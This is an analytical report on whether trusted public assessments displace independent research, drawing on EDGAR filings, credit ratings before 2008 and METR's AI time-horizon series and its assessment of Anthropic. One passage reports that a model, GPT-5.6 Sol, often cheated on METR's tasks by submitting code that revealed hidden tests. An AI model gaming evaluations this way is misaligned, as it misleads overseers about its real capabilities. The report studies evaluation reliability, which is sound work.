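*More is Less* offers further field evidence from US companies' official filings, which went online in stages between 1993 and 1996 through a system called EDGAR. Before that, investors had to wait for reports in the post, visit one of a few public reading rooms or follow the news. Managers can learn from their own company's share price if investors know things that they don't. After a company's filings went online, its investment became 36.9% less sensitive to the ratio of its market value to the cost of its assets. The study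 interprets this as a sign that investors relied more on the filings and did less research elsewhere, so managers could learn less from the share price.

The staged rollout makes this a better test than a simple before-and-after comparison, because companies whose filings weren't yet online provide a benchmark. But it doesn't measure how much research anyone did, and managers might have paid less attention to share prices for other reasons.

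None of this field evidence clearly shows crowding in. If private forecasts improve when a central bank becomes more open, its announcements may have prompted more research, as a public estimate can in Aoyagi's trading model, or forecasters may have just copied the bank's good forecasts.

### How far this carries over to AI

The laboratory results are direct evidence about research, but the stakes were tiny. A private signal cost about half a euro cent in the Utrecht experiment and about eight cents in the Spanish one. People also bought more than theory predicted. In the jar experiment, students who had seen two balls of one colour bought another 53.5% of the time, compared with a predicted rate of about 15%. Even when the public signal in Utrecht was 1,600 times as precise as the private one, about one student in twelve still bought the private one. Curiosity might likewise keep some AI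 analysts working, but getting a budget to satisfy curiosity is harder than spending half a cent.

The students also knew exactly how accurate each signal was. Readers of METR's assessments don't, because even a published confidence interval can't cover every mistake in the choice of tasks. Middeldorp and Rosenkranz cite a model by Dale, Orphanides and Österholm in which people who can't learn how precise a central bank's information is may overreact to what it says. The laboratory results could therefore understate how closely people would follow a monitor that was less accurate than it looked.

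AI has far fewer investigators than a financial market. Suppose that each one independently reaches the right yes-or-no answer 80% of the time, and that the public goes with the majority. With 15 investigators, the majority is wrong about 0.4% of the time, and if eight stop, this rises only to about 3%. With three investigators, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time, and if two stop, the remaining one is wrong 20% of the time.

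No market price combines what AI investigators know, either. In the laboratory markets, someone who bought no information could still learn from other people's trades. An AI analyst mostly learns about other people's evidence when they publish it or tell her, so a developer's private findings may never reach her. The harm that Kool and colleagues describe can't occur without a market price, although reviews of other people's studies face a similar harm.

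The students learned the asset's value within minutes, so they could see over many rounds whether their purchases had been worthwhile. Economic forecasters usually find out what inflation was within a year or two. Someone asking whether AI sped up a developer's research may wait much longer, and later evidence may not settle the question. An analyst who stopped checking METR's answer could go years without learning whether that was a mistake.

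## Credit ratings before and after 2008

A credit rating is a published opinion on how likely a borrower or a security is to default. Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch produce most ratings, and investors can usually read them for free. Investors trusted the ratings of American mortgage securities for years, and bought trillions of dollars' worth of securities with the top rating. The ratings began to fail in 2007, and in little more than a year most of these investors learned that they should have checked them. The models so far also leave out that regulators had written ratings into their rules, which gave investors a reason to use ratings even if they doubted them.

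### How risky mortgages became triple-A securities

A bank would pool thousands of home loans and sell claims on the repayments, known as mortgage-backed securities. It ranked the claims so that the lowest took the first losses and the highest lost money only after all those below them had been wiped out. The rating agencies estimated the pool's possible losses and decided how much of the deal to rate triple-A, their top rating. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) puts that share at 80–95% for a typical deal.

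Suppose the top 85% of a deal has a triple-A rating, and each default loses half the value of the loan. Triple-A investors then lose money only if more than 30% of borrowers default. If each of 1,000 borrowers has a 10% chance of defaulting, independently of the others, this will practically never happen. Now suppose instead that house prices have a 10% chance of falling, and that 55% of borrowers default if prices fall and 5% default if they don't. The average default rate is still 10%, but triple-A investors now have a 10% chance of losing about 15% of their money.

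So the rating depended heavily on how far defaults would move together. In *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011), a US Senate subcommittee concluded that the agencies had too little data on how high-risk mortgages perform when house prices stall or fall. It also faulted the agencies' assumptions about correlation and their failure to spend money on improving their models.

Banks then repackaged many of the lower-ranked claims into new securities called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), and the agencies rated those too. Suppose a CDO holds one low-ranked claim from each of 100 pools, and all of them fail together if house prices fall, which has a 10% chance of happening. If the claims instead failed independently, each with a 10% chance, the chance of more than 30 failing would be below one in ten million. The agencies underestimated this shared risk twice, first in rating the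 original claims and again in rating the CDOs. Adelino (2010), in *Essays on Securitization and the Resolution of Financial Distress*, notes that ratings collapsed furthest for CDOs of this kind.

Moody's alone rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*. Issuers paid for the ratings. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* puts the agencies' revenue from issuers at close to $5 billion in 2006. An issuer who disliked one agency's rating could go to another agency, a practice known as ratings shopping.

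### Rules as a separate reason to rely on ratings

From 2002, US regulators counted mortgage securities rated triple-A or double-A at only 20% of their value when calculating how much capital a bank needed. At the usual international minimum of 8% of risk-weighted assets, a bank with $100 million of these securities needed to hold $1.6 million of capital against them instead of $8 million. The requirement was the same even if the bank's own analysts thought the securities were much riskier than their rating suggested.

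Investment mandates, the contracts that limit what a fund manager can buy, also relied on ratings. Some investors, such as pension funds, could buy only securities with suitable ratings.

The lone analyst's example can show what such rules do to research. Suppose rules settle a share r of her decisions by reference to the public estimate, and she is free to use her judgement for the rest. Her own evidence is now useful for only 1 − r of her decisions, so she stops buying it when:

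q + x = √((1 − r)/c)

As before, q is public precision, x is her own, and c is 0.04.

| Share of decisions settled by rules | Total precision at which she stops buying | Own precision she buys if q is 0.5 | Own precision she buys if q is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 84% | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

She would do 5 units of research if there were no public estimate. A poor estimate, with a precision of 0.5, reduces that by only half a unit when she is free to ignore it, but by 2 units when rules settle half her decisions. The rules reduce her research because her findings wouldn't change what she has to do, not because the estimate is good, so this isn't crowding out in the usual sense. If rules settle all her decisions, she does no research however bad the estimate gets, even after a scandal about its quality.

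The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to explain the crisis, attributed investors' reliance on credit ratings to both trust and rules. It concluded that "Investors relied on them, often blindly", and that some investors had to use ratings or faced capital rules based on them (quoted on the finance blog Calculated Risk, 2011). Four members dissented from this majority view (Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*). The conclusion doesn't separate how much of the reliance came from trust and how much from rules.

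### Looking for research in the yields

If investors did their own research, they should have demanded a higher yield from the weaker of two securities with the same rating. Adelino tested this on 67,412 mortgage securities from 5,712 deals, drawn from data covering about 80% of those issued in the US from 2003 to 2007. He measured how far each security's yield at issue exceeded that of US government debt, and checked whether this gap predicted later downgrades among securities with the same rating. He controlled for each security's type, maturity and time of issue, but not for anything about the underlying loans, to give yields the best chance of reflecting what investors knew about those loans.

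The fall in house prices then showed which securities were weak. The agencies had downgraded almost no securities by June 2007, but by September 2008 they had downgraded over 60% of those issued in 2006.

Yields contained information that ratings missed. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of yields raised the probability of a downgrade by 12–18% and of a default by 23–33%. But when Adelino looked at each rating separately, the results for triple-A differed from the rest.

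| Rating at issue | Securities | Share downgraded by September 2008 | Extra chance of a downgrade at a fairly high yield, compared with a fairly low one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple-A | 11,752 | 19.5% | 0.1 percentage points |
| Double-A | 9,633 | 48.4% | 2.8 |
| Single-A | 8,843 | 60.7% | 3.9 |
| Triple-B | 9,662 | 68.7% | 6.3 |
| Double-B | 1,154 | 84.9% | 5.8 |

The triple-A row includes only the lowest-ranked triple-A claims in each pool, which were the most exposed to losses. Its estimate is the only one in the last column that isn't statistically significant, because it is close to zero rather than unusually noisy. For each extra percentage point of yield, the chance of a downgrade rose by 6.3 points for double-A and 0.1 points for triple-A (95% interval roughly −1.4 to 1.6).

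Adelino also looked at cases in which investors and agencies disagreed, such as single-A securities with higher yields than triple-B ones issued in the same quarter. The agencies were later 11 percentage points more likely to downgrade those single-A securities than the triple-B ones, so investors had been the better judges. Between triple-A and double-A securities, the ratings were more accurate than investors except where the gap in yields was extreme.

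So the Commission's word "blindly" is unfair to people who bought the lower-rated securities. But triple-A securities made up about 90% of the sample by value, and there is little evidence that their buyers did independent research.

The triple-A result is also less solid than it looks in the table. By September 2008, higher yields went with more downgrades among triple-A securities issued in 2005, 2006 and 2007, and among those with fixed interest rates, but with fewer downgrades among those issued in 2003 and 2004. The near-zero figure is therefore partly the result of positive and negative results offsetting each other, and some of these results change sign depending on the quarter in which downgrades are counted. Triple-A yields probably helped to predict downgrades, but far less reliably than yields on lower-rated securities.

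They also predicted downgrades in the largest quarter of deals. Adelino suggests that investors could more easily justify the cost of investigating a large deal because they could buy more of it. This fits the earlier example with start-up costs.

### Was it the ratings that stopped the research?

Buyers of triple-A securities might have done little research even without ratings. Adelino gives a model of this, which can be simplified as follows. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a crash. A good $100 million pool loses $5 million in normal times and $15 million in a crash, while a bad pool of the same size loses $10 million and $25 million. The junior claim absorbs the first $15 million of losses, and the senior claim is owed the other $85 million.

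In normal times the junior claim pays $10 million if the pool is good and $5 million if it is bad. In a crash it pays nothing either way. On average, the junior claim pays $4.75 million more with a good pool than with a bad one. The senior claim pays in full unless the pool is bad and there is a crash, in which case it pays $75 million, so its average difference is only $0.5 million. Research costing $1 million can therefore be worthwhile for a junior buyer, but never for a senior buyer who cares only about the average payout.

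The senior buyer's choice is sensible, although she may believe a crash is unlikely partly because of the rating. But every senior buyer makes the same choice, so they are all uninformed when a crash comes.

Triple-A and lower-rated securities may also have had different buyers. Adelino cites figures showing that one group of investment vehicles sponsored by US banks held 94% of its assets in triple-A securities, while specialist mortgage funds bought much more of the lower-rated kind. Those vehicles had a regulatory reason to prefer triple-A, since their banks would need little capital if they had to take the assets back. The yields can't separate the effects of this difference in buyers, trust in the ratings, and the low value of researching a senior claim.

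The difficulty of the research probably mattered too. Ghent, Torous and Valkanov (2016) found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a deal's complexity was associated with a 17% increase in defaults on its triple-A securities, yet investors didn't demand higher yields on complex deals. In *Good News Is No News?*, Ammer and Clinton studied more than 1,300 rating changes in the years before the crisis. Prices of asset-backed securities fell less before a downgrade than bond prices had in earlier studies, which suggests that buyers of asset-backed securities relied more on the agencies.

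### Honest mistakes and paying customers

The errors were very large. In normal times, the agencies downgraded about 1% of triple-A securities of this general type each year. By the end of 2008, about half of the single-A mortgage securities from 2006 and 78% of the triple-B ones were rated CCC or lower, far below investment grade. A downgraded security doesn't necessarily lose money, though. Hardly any of the triple-A securities in Adelino's sample had fallen to a near-default rating by September 2008, even though the agencies had downgraded 16% of them.

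If the rating agencies had been captured by the issuers who paid them, they should have favoured those who brought in the most fees, whereas an honest mistake about house prices should have affected all issuers in much the same way. He, Qian and Strahan (2010), in *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, compared large and small issuers from 2000 to 2006. Large issuers got triple-A ratings on a greater share of each deal, and the prices of their securities fell further when the market turned. The difference in price falls was concentrated in deals from 2004 to 2006. This looks like favouritism, and He and colleagues interpret it that way, but it isn't proof, because large issuers might have had worse loans in ways that the agencies honestly missed.

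Some investors seem to have suspected a problem. In *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2011), He, Qian and Strahan found that buyers demanded higher yields from large issuers during the boom, even on triple-A securities. That is further evidence that triple-A buyers did at least some research. But prices later fell, which suggests that the yields they demanded were still too low.

Other evidence is harder to assign to one cause. Ashcraft and colleagues found that rating standards slipped between 2005 and mid-2007, although the ratings remained informative because riskier pools still got smaller triple-A shares. An earlier version of their work showed that public data available when the securities were issued could predict their performance better than the ratings did, so the agencies made mistakes they could have avoided. They may have been careless, or they may have seen little point in paying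 for better models while issuers were happy with the old ones. In the second case, paying customers can capture an agency without anyone deliberately changing a rating.

The model errors spread because the agencies' methods had similar weaknesses. About 78% of the securities in Adelino's sample had ratings from more than one agency. A second rating adds little if both agencies lack data on the same kind of crash, even though it looks like an independent check.

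Inflated ratings had effects because rules relied on them, as well as because people trusted them. A generous rating reduced a bank's capital requirement, satisfied a fund's mandate and made a security easier to put into a CDO, even if nobody involved believed the rating. Calculations of the harm from a captured monitor usually assume that readers choose how much weight to give it, but regulation and contracts had fixed much of the weight given to credit ratings.

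Bayona, Peia and Vlahu (2023), in *Credit Ratings and Investments*, ran a laboratory game in which participants did better if they coordinated their investments. Ratings affected participants' choices mainly by changing what they expected others to do, as a positive α predicts. Bayona and colleagues think the good effects of inflated ratings probably outweigh the bad, since optimism can help worthwhile firms get funding. That seems much less reassuring when the money goes into mortgages that borrowers can't repay.

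The Center for Public Integrity reports that the credit rating agencies gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and CDOs in the first two weeks of July 2007. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds and Standard & Poor's put $7.35 billion on watch for possible downgrades. Thousands more downgrades followed over the next few months, and banks couldn't sell the bonds.

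### Taking ratings out of the rules

Section 939A of the Dodd–Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, was meant to remove the legal reason for relying on ratings. The Federal Reserve's *Report on Credit Ratings* (2011) explains that federal agencies had a year to find every regulation that required an assessment of creditworthiness or referred to credit ratings. They then had to replace the references with other standards. Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance* quotes the law as letting each agency choose the standard it thought appropriate.

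Replacing the references to ratings was harder than finding them and took much longer. The Federal Reserve identified 46 in its own review, according to CLMR's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*. HousingWire's *Dodd-Frank ban on ratings delays U.S. implementing Basel rule* describes how the ban delayed US adoption of new international capital standards because they relied on ratings. The US securities regulator did not replace the references in one of its rules until June 2023. Lizarraga (2023), one of its commissioners, said the new standard relies on credit risk models, with safeguards against manipulation.

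The Financial Stability Board's *Principles for Reducing Reliance on CRA Ratings* (2010) went further and asked investors to do their own analysis. The Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, said that official use of ratings had reduced banks' and investors' capacity to assess credit risk. This is about as close as regulators have come to saying that a public assessment displaced private research, but the Board did not measure how much was displaced.

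Under the principles, large banks should assess everything they hold, while small ones can concentrate on whatever could seriously affect them. The Financial Stability Board suggested limiting the share of a portfolio that relies only on ratings, and requiring more capital for investments that a bank hasn't assessed itself. It also wanted banks to disclose how much they hadn't assessed. It recognised that agencies save small investors a lot of duplicated work, and that banks might rate their own holdings too generously. Because investors sometimes have less access to information than the agencies, it asked issuers to publish enough for investors to reach their own conclusions.

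Progress was slow, and alternatives to ratings were hard to find. According to Investment Executive, a trade publication, the Board said in a later review that authorities "need to accelerate work" to end mechanical reliance on ratings.

Private contracts moved in the opposite direction. Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2020), in *The Use of Credit Ratings in Financial Markets*, used text analysis to study the mandates of US bond funds. References to ratings increased slowly from 1999 to 2018, and this trend did not reverse after the crisis. The share of funds that did not use ratings fell from about 10% in 2010 to about 6% in 2018. New funds used ratings more than the funds that closed, and surviving funds added references over time.

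The funds' continued use of ratings could be reasonable. Baghai and colleagues point out that most of these funds hold corporate, municipal and government bonds, while the worst losses were on mortgage securities and similar products. Funds may also lack a practical alternative, or they may use ratings because everyone else does and a shared scale makes funds easier to compare. If the last explanation is right, funds could keep using ratings even if a better measure became available.

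None of this shows whether investors rebuilt their own research. A fund that can buy only investment-grade bonds might still study each one closely. Bill Gross, who ran the bond manager PIMCO, said in 2010 that his business would get along fine without ratings, according to Brookings. Few investors are as large as PIMCO. The mandates do show that removing ratings from federal rules didn't lead funds to stop using them as limits.

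A full recovery isn't guaranteed in theory either. In a model by Veldkamp and Kurlat (2016), the effect of ending a ratings requirement depends on how many investors an asset has. If there are many, most buy ratings themselves, and if there are few, the issuer provides one. In between, the market doesn't provide full information and the asset's price falls. Even when the private market for information collapses, neither investors nor issuers in the model would want the requirement back, though people outside the market who bear the cost of a crash might.

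### Are AI monitors like rating agencies?

METR's funding is much less worrying than the rating agencies' was, because a developer can't reward a favourable finding with more business. But a developer could restrict METR's access to its models after an unfavourable one. Ratings shopping would also become possible if an audit law let developers choose their own auditors.

A bigger difference for now is that no regulator appears to have tied anything like a bank's capital requirement to METR's time horizon, so an analyst who doubts the figure is free to act on her doubts. A loss of trust in METR should therefore revive private investigation more easily than a loss of trust in ratings did. This could change if governments, insurers or investors started writing time-horizon thresholds into rules and contracts. Experience with fund mandates suggests such thresholds could be very hard to remove,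 even after a serious failure.

Other parts of the comparison are stronger. Investors seem to have done the least research on the securities with the most reassuring rating. A METR finding that AI is nowhere near automating its own research might also get less scrutiny than an alarming one, so a bias towards reassurance could last longer than a bias towards alarm. A second AI monitor that uses the same benchmarks as the first may be no more of an independent check than a second credit rating was.

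It would also be harder to discover afterwards what had gone wrong with AI assessments. Adelino could compare tens of thousands of ratings with the yields investors had demanded, and then with what happened when house prices fell. AI monitors publish far fewer assessments, and there is no market yield to show how much their readers had investigated for themselves.

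## METR's time-horizon series

Forecasters, investors, governments and AI companies have drawn on METR's time horizons since the first ones came out in March 2025, though no regulator requires anyone to use them. A mistake in the series could therefore turn up in many places at once. But METR publishes much of its data, and outsiders have used it to look for mistakes, which suggests that trust hasn't stopped everyone from checking.

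### From timed tasks to one number

METR measures how hard a task is by paying skilled professionals to do it and timing them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years' experience on average, and the tasks are self-contained problems that a computer can score. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. METR uses estimates where it has no reliable times. The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the longest take about 30 hours.

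METR then has each AI model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve that predicts how often the model succeeds at a task of length t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, h is 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a β of roughly 0.6. The curve predicts 98% success on a one-minute task, 70% on a three-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task.

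A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can do any job that takes a person 12 hours. METR's professionals are new to each project, so someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner. Models also do much better on some tasks than on others of the same length. Among tasks about as long as GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

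### Where the series stands

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026), using its larger suite, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

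Newer models then began to exceed what the tasks could measure. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person that long. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it tested the model on five tasks relevant to AI research, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget.

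Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the newest update on 20 November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse when a task calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

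### Many forecasts, one set of tasks

Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI progress, has called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

| User | What it takes from METR | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The trend, to forecast when AI could automate coding | Its own model and judgement |
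| Forecasting Research Institute | The subject of some survey questions | New opinions from experts and skilled forecasters, but no new tests |
| UK AI Security Institute | The 80% horizons | A new fit to METR's data and, separately, results from its own cyber tasks |
| Anthropic | The trend, in public statements about AI progress | No new test results for this claim, though it has plenty of internal evidence |

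Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures straight from METR, so it isn't an independent check.

These groups quote similar doubling times. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute got 4.2 months, AI Futures 4 to 4.5, and Anthropic roughly four. An independent reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, got 4.3. Their agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend much on who fits the trend. But all of these figures depend on METR's tasks, human timings and model runs, so the agreement is very little evidence about whether METR chose the right tasks.

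Investors also rely on the series. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street studying the chart for signs that the boom is fading, and AI companies competing for higher scores. That gives companies a motive to build models that do well on METR's kind of task, which would raise the models' scores more than their general usefulness. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the suite's public tasks.

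### What the March 2026 correction did to forecasts

For a time, possibly since the first release, METR's curve-fitting included an unintended penalty on steep curves, which made every curve a little too flat. As Alexander Barry explains in a METR note (METR, 2026), a strong model has mostly attempted tasks shorter than its horizon, so the data mainly determine its curve at shorter task lengths, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. The correction on 3 March 2026 cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' horizons changed less.

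METR announced the mistake itself but didn't say in its note who first noticed it. The analysis code was public, so an outsider could have found the mistake.

The error affected every forecast that used the uncorrected figures, but it was small. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if horizons double every four months, it delays each milestone by five or six weeks. It would also lengthen the 89-day doubling time to about 92 days, assuming the oldest models' horizons stayed the same. AI Futures updated its timelines in April and the UK AI Security Institute published its fit in May, so both could have used corrected data. None of the four users in the table appears to have announced a revision because of the correction, but that isn't much evidence of carelessness when the change is so small.

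Forecasters add far bigger uncertainties of their own. In the reanalysis, METR's data fit steady exponential growth and accelerating growth about equally well. Under steady growth, models would reach a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, and under one form of accelerating growth they would reach it in November 2027. For a horizon of 125 years, which the reanalysis links to AI Futures' threshold for automated coding, the dates are July 2032 and December 2029. Two forecasters who trust METR completely can therefore disagree by more than two years. This limits how far METR's mistakes can push everyone to the same wrong answer about dates well into the future, but both forecasters would still start from the same estimate of what AI can do now.

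### Larger problems, and who found them

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain that starting point can be. The model often cheated, for instance by submitting code that revealed a task's hidden tests. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. It estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts that involved cheating. The gap between the lowest and highest figures is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling.

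METR reported this problem even though OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. That is some evidence against capture, but it doesn't show what would happen with a finding that OpenAI minded more.

METR also disclosed that it had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. It estimated the rest, and Barry found that one estimate in five is probably off by more than a factor of four. Many of the longest estimates are probably too high, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. Barry thinks correcting for this could cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, but he is very unsure.

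Under this method, a model's horizon can fall when the model does better. When Barry changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it fell more steeply. When he used only the private tasks, the horizon was about 7 hours. Most of the reasonable alternatives he tried gave recent models shorter horizons, though usually still within METR's wide confidence intervals. So the latest figures seem more likely to be too high than too low, and anyone who uses them would share that bias.

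Changing the tasks also changes the estimates. METR's January 2026 task suite lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR pointed this out when it released the suite.

Outsiders have found other weaknesses, mostly by studying what METR had published:

- In December 2025, *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that the original suite had only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range in which the best models were improving that year.
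- *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objected in 2026 that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and the obviously better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlapped.
- Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the tasks in 2025 but rejected human time as a measure of their difficulty for AI.
- Witkin argued that the tasks were unrealistic and that METR had timed a small, biased sample of people.

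In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in October. He found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as their length rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 at the end of 2024, the best models passed through most of that easy range. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 may therefore come from how METR measures difficulty. This is an inference from Fithian's result, and it can't explain the whole speed-up, since horizons kept growing quickly after models left that range.

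Outside checks can also be wrong. The reanalysis at first claimed that METR's 80% horizons described a task of average difficulty for its length, and that a random task of that length would be much harder for AI. People who work with METR replied that its method already came close to measuring a random task, and the reanalyst withdrew the claim about METR's method. A statistician who does some work with METR had built a similar model, and it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, rather than far shorter as the reanalysis had implied. The exchange looks like healthy scrutiny, and it required people on both sides who had worked with the data.

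The same statistician considered the lack of human completion times for some tasks one of the most straightforward limitations, and was surprised that so few critics discussed it. METR had disclosed this, so the oversight is a small sign that important details can go unchecked even when there is plenty of public argument.

### New evidence since March 2025

METR's published code and data make it easy to fit a different curve to its results. This is an example of a public assessment making further research easier, as described under "Models in which public assessments increase private research". But only about 15% of the tasks are public, because AI companies could train on the rest if they were published. Outsiders therefore can't rerun most of the tasks, and Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. Outsiders also have only the average human time for each task,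 so they can't easily tell how uncertain that average is.

METR itself extended the method to some new fields. In July, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. In a later note, METR (2026) reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, while horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR has also tried a separate measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports values of $0 to $3,300 for six models working on one machine-learning problem. These projects make METR less dependent on one method, but they don't count as crowding in, because METR did the research itself.

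WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems from outside METR, provides a more useful comparison. By February 2026, time horizons estimated from it were doubling about every five months, supporting METR's rough growth rate, but they were almost four times as long as METR's.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It doesn't depend on how long tasks take humans, so a mistake in METR's timings wouldn't affect it. In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before, which supports METR's finding that progress sped up. METR used Anthropic's version of the index in its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, according to The Indian Express, so METR itself sees value in a second measure. But benchmarks tend to use tasks that a computer can score, so both measures could miss the same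 weaknesses in AI.

Developers' records of real work can reveal some of those weaknesses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often its agents complete research tasks on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly two hours in October, far below the 12 hours METR had given Opus 4.6 in February. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these and Google's to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts based on it badly overstate what AI can do in real research.

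Naam has a good case about the level of the time horizons, though part of the gap may be because METR times people who don't know the project. The growth rate is less clear. OpenAI's agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the task length they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. That is compatible with METR's trend. But between June and October, Naam finds much slower growth at 80% success, the rate that matters more to anyone who needs reliable work.

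Here is the outside work in order, with what each piece added:

| Date | Work | New test results? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | *How to game the METR plot* | No, it examined METR's tasks |
| By December 2025 | Epoch AI's Capabilities Index | Some, since Epoch AI runs part of the testing itself |
| By February 2026 | Time horizons from WeirdML | Yes, on different tasks |
| Early 2026 | *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* | No, it refitted METR's data |
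| May 2026 | UK AI Security Institute's cyber results | Yes |
| October 2026 | Fithian | No, he refitted METR's data |
| March–October 2026 | OpenAI's internal success rates | Yes |
| November 2026 | Naam | No, he compared METR's chart with companies' data |

### Has METR crowded research in or out?

The table rules out the extreme version of crowding out, in which everyone trusts METR and nobody investigates. METR has clearly prompted a lot of reanalysis, because critics wouldn't otherwise have had its data. Reanalysis can expose a bad curve or an overconfident forecast, but it produces no new test results.

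There is much less evidence that METR has prompted others to gather new data. OpenAI needs to know how well its agents do research whether or not METR publishes a chart, and the UK AI Security Institute tests models as part of its job. WeirdML's time horizons are a better example, since someone applied METR's idea to other tasks, but the benchmark might have existed without METR.

Crowding out is just as hard to demonstrate, because a cancelled project leaves no results. Cost may also explain why few groups compete with METR. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers could take that much time away from their jobs.

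A count of the data collected by groups other than METR before and after March 2025 would largely settle whether METR's series discourages others from investigating. For each quarter from about 2023, it would record how many of these groups collected new evidence on the length of tasks AI can complete, how many models and tasks they tested, how many hours of human work they timed, and how much they spent. It would exclude refits of METR's data and list developers separately from governments and independent groups.

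The count would also need a comparison with a similar area of AI testing that has no equally trusted public figure, because interest in AI was growing everywhere. If the number of groups gathering data on task length rose from 10 to 15 while the number in the comparison area rose from 10 to 20, that would point towards crowding out, even though more groups were studying task length than before. If the number studying task length rose to 30 instead, that would point towards crowding in. Nobody appears to have published such a count.

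## METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders could look for mistakes in METR's time horizons because METR had published much of the data. They can do far less to check its November 2026 finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The evidence came from Anthropic's internal records, and Anthropic decided how much of it METR could publish.

### Eleven weeks with the company's records

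METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November, a week after the work ended. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which also includes staff surveys, spending on AI agents and measures of how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

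Anthropic turned down a few of METR's requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. METR also didn't try the unreleased models itself, so it took the newest models' scores from Anthropic's records. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models.

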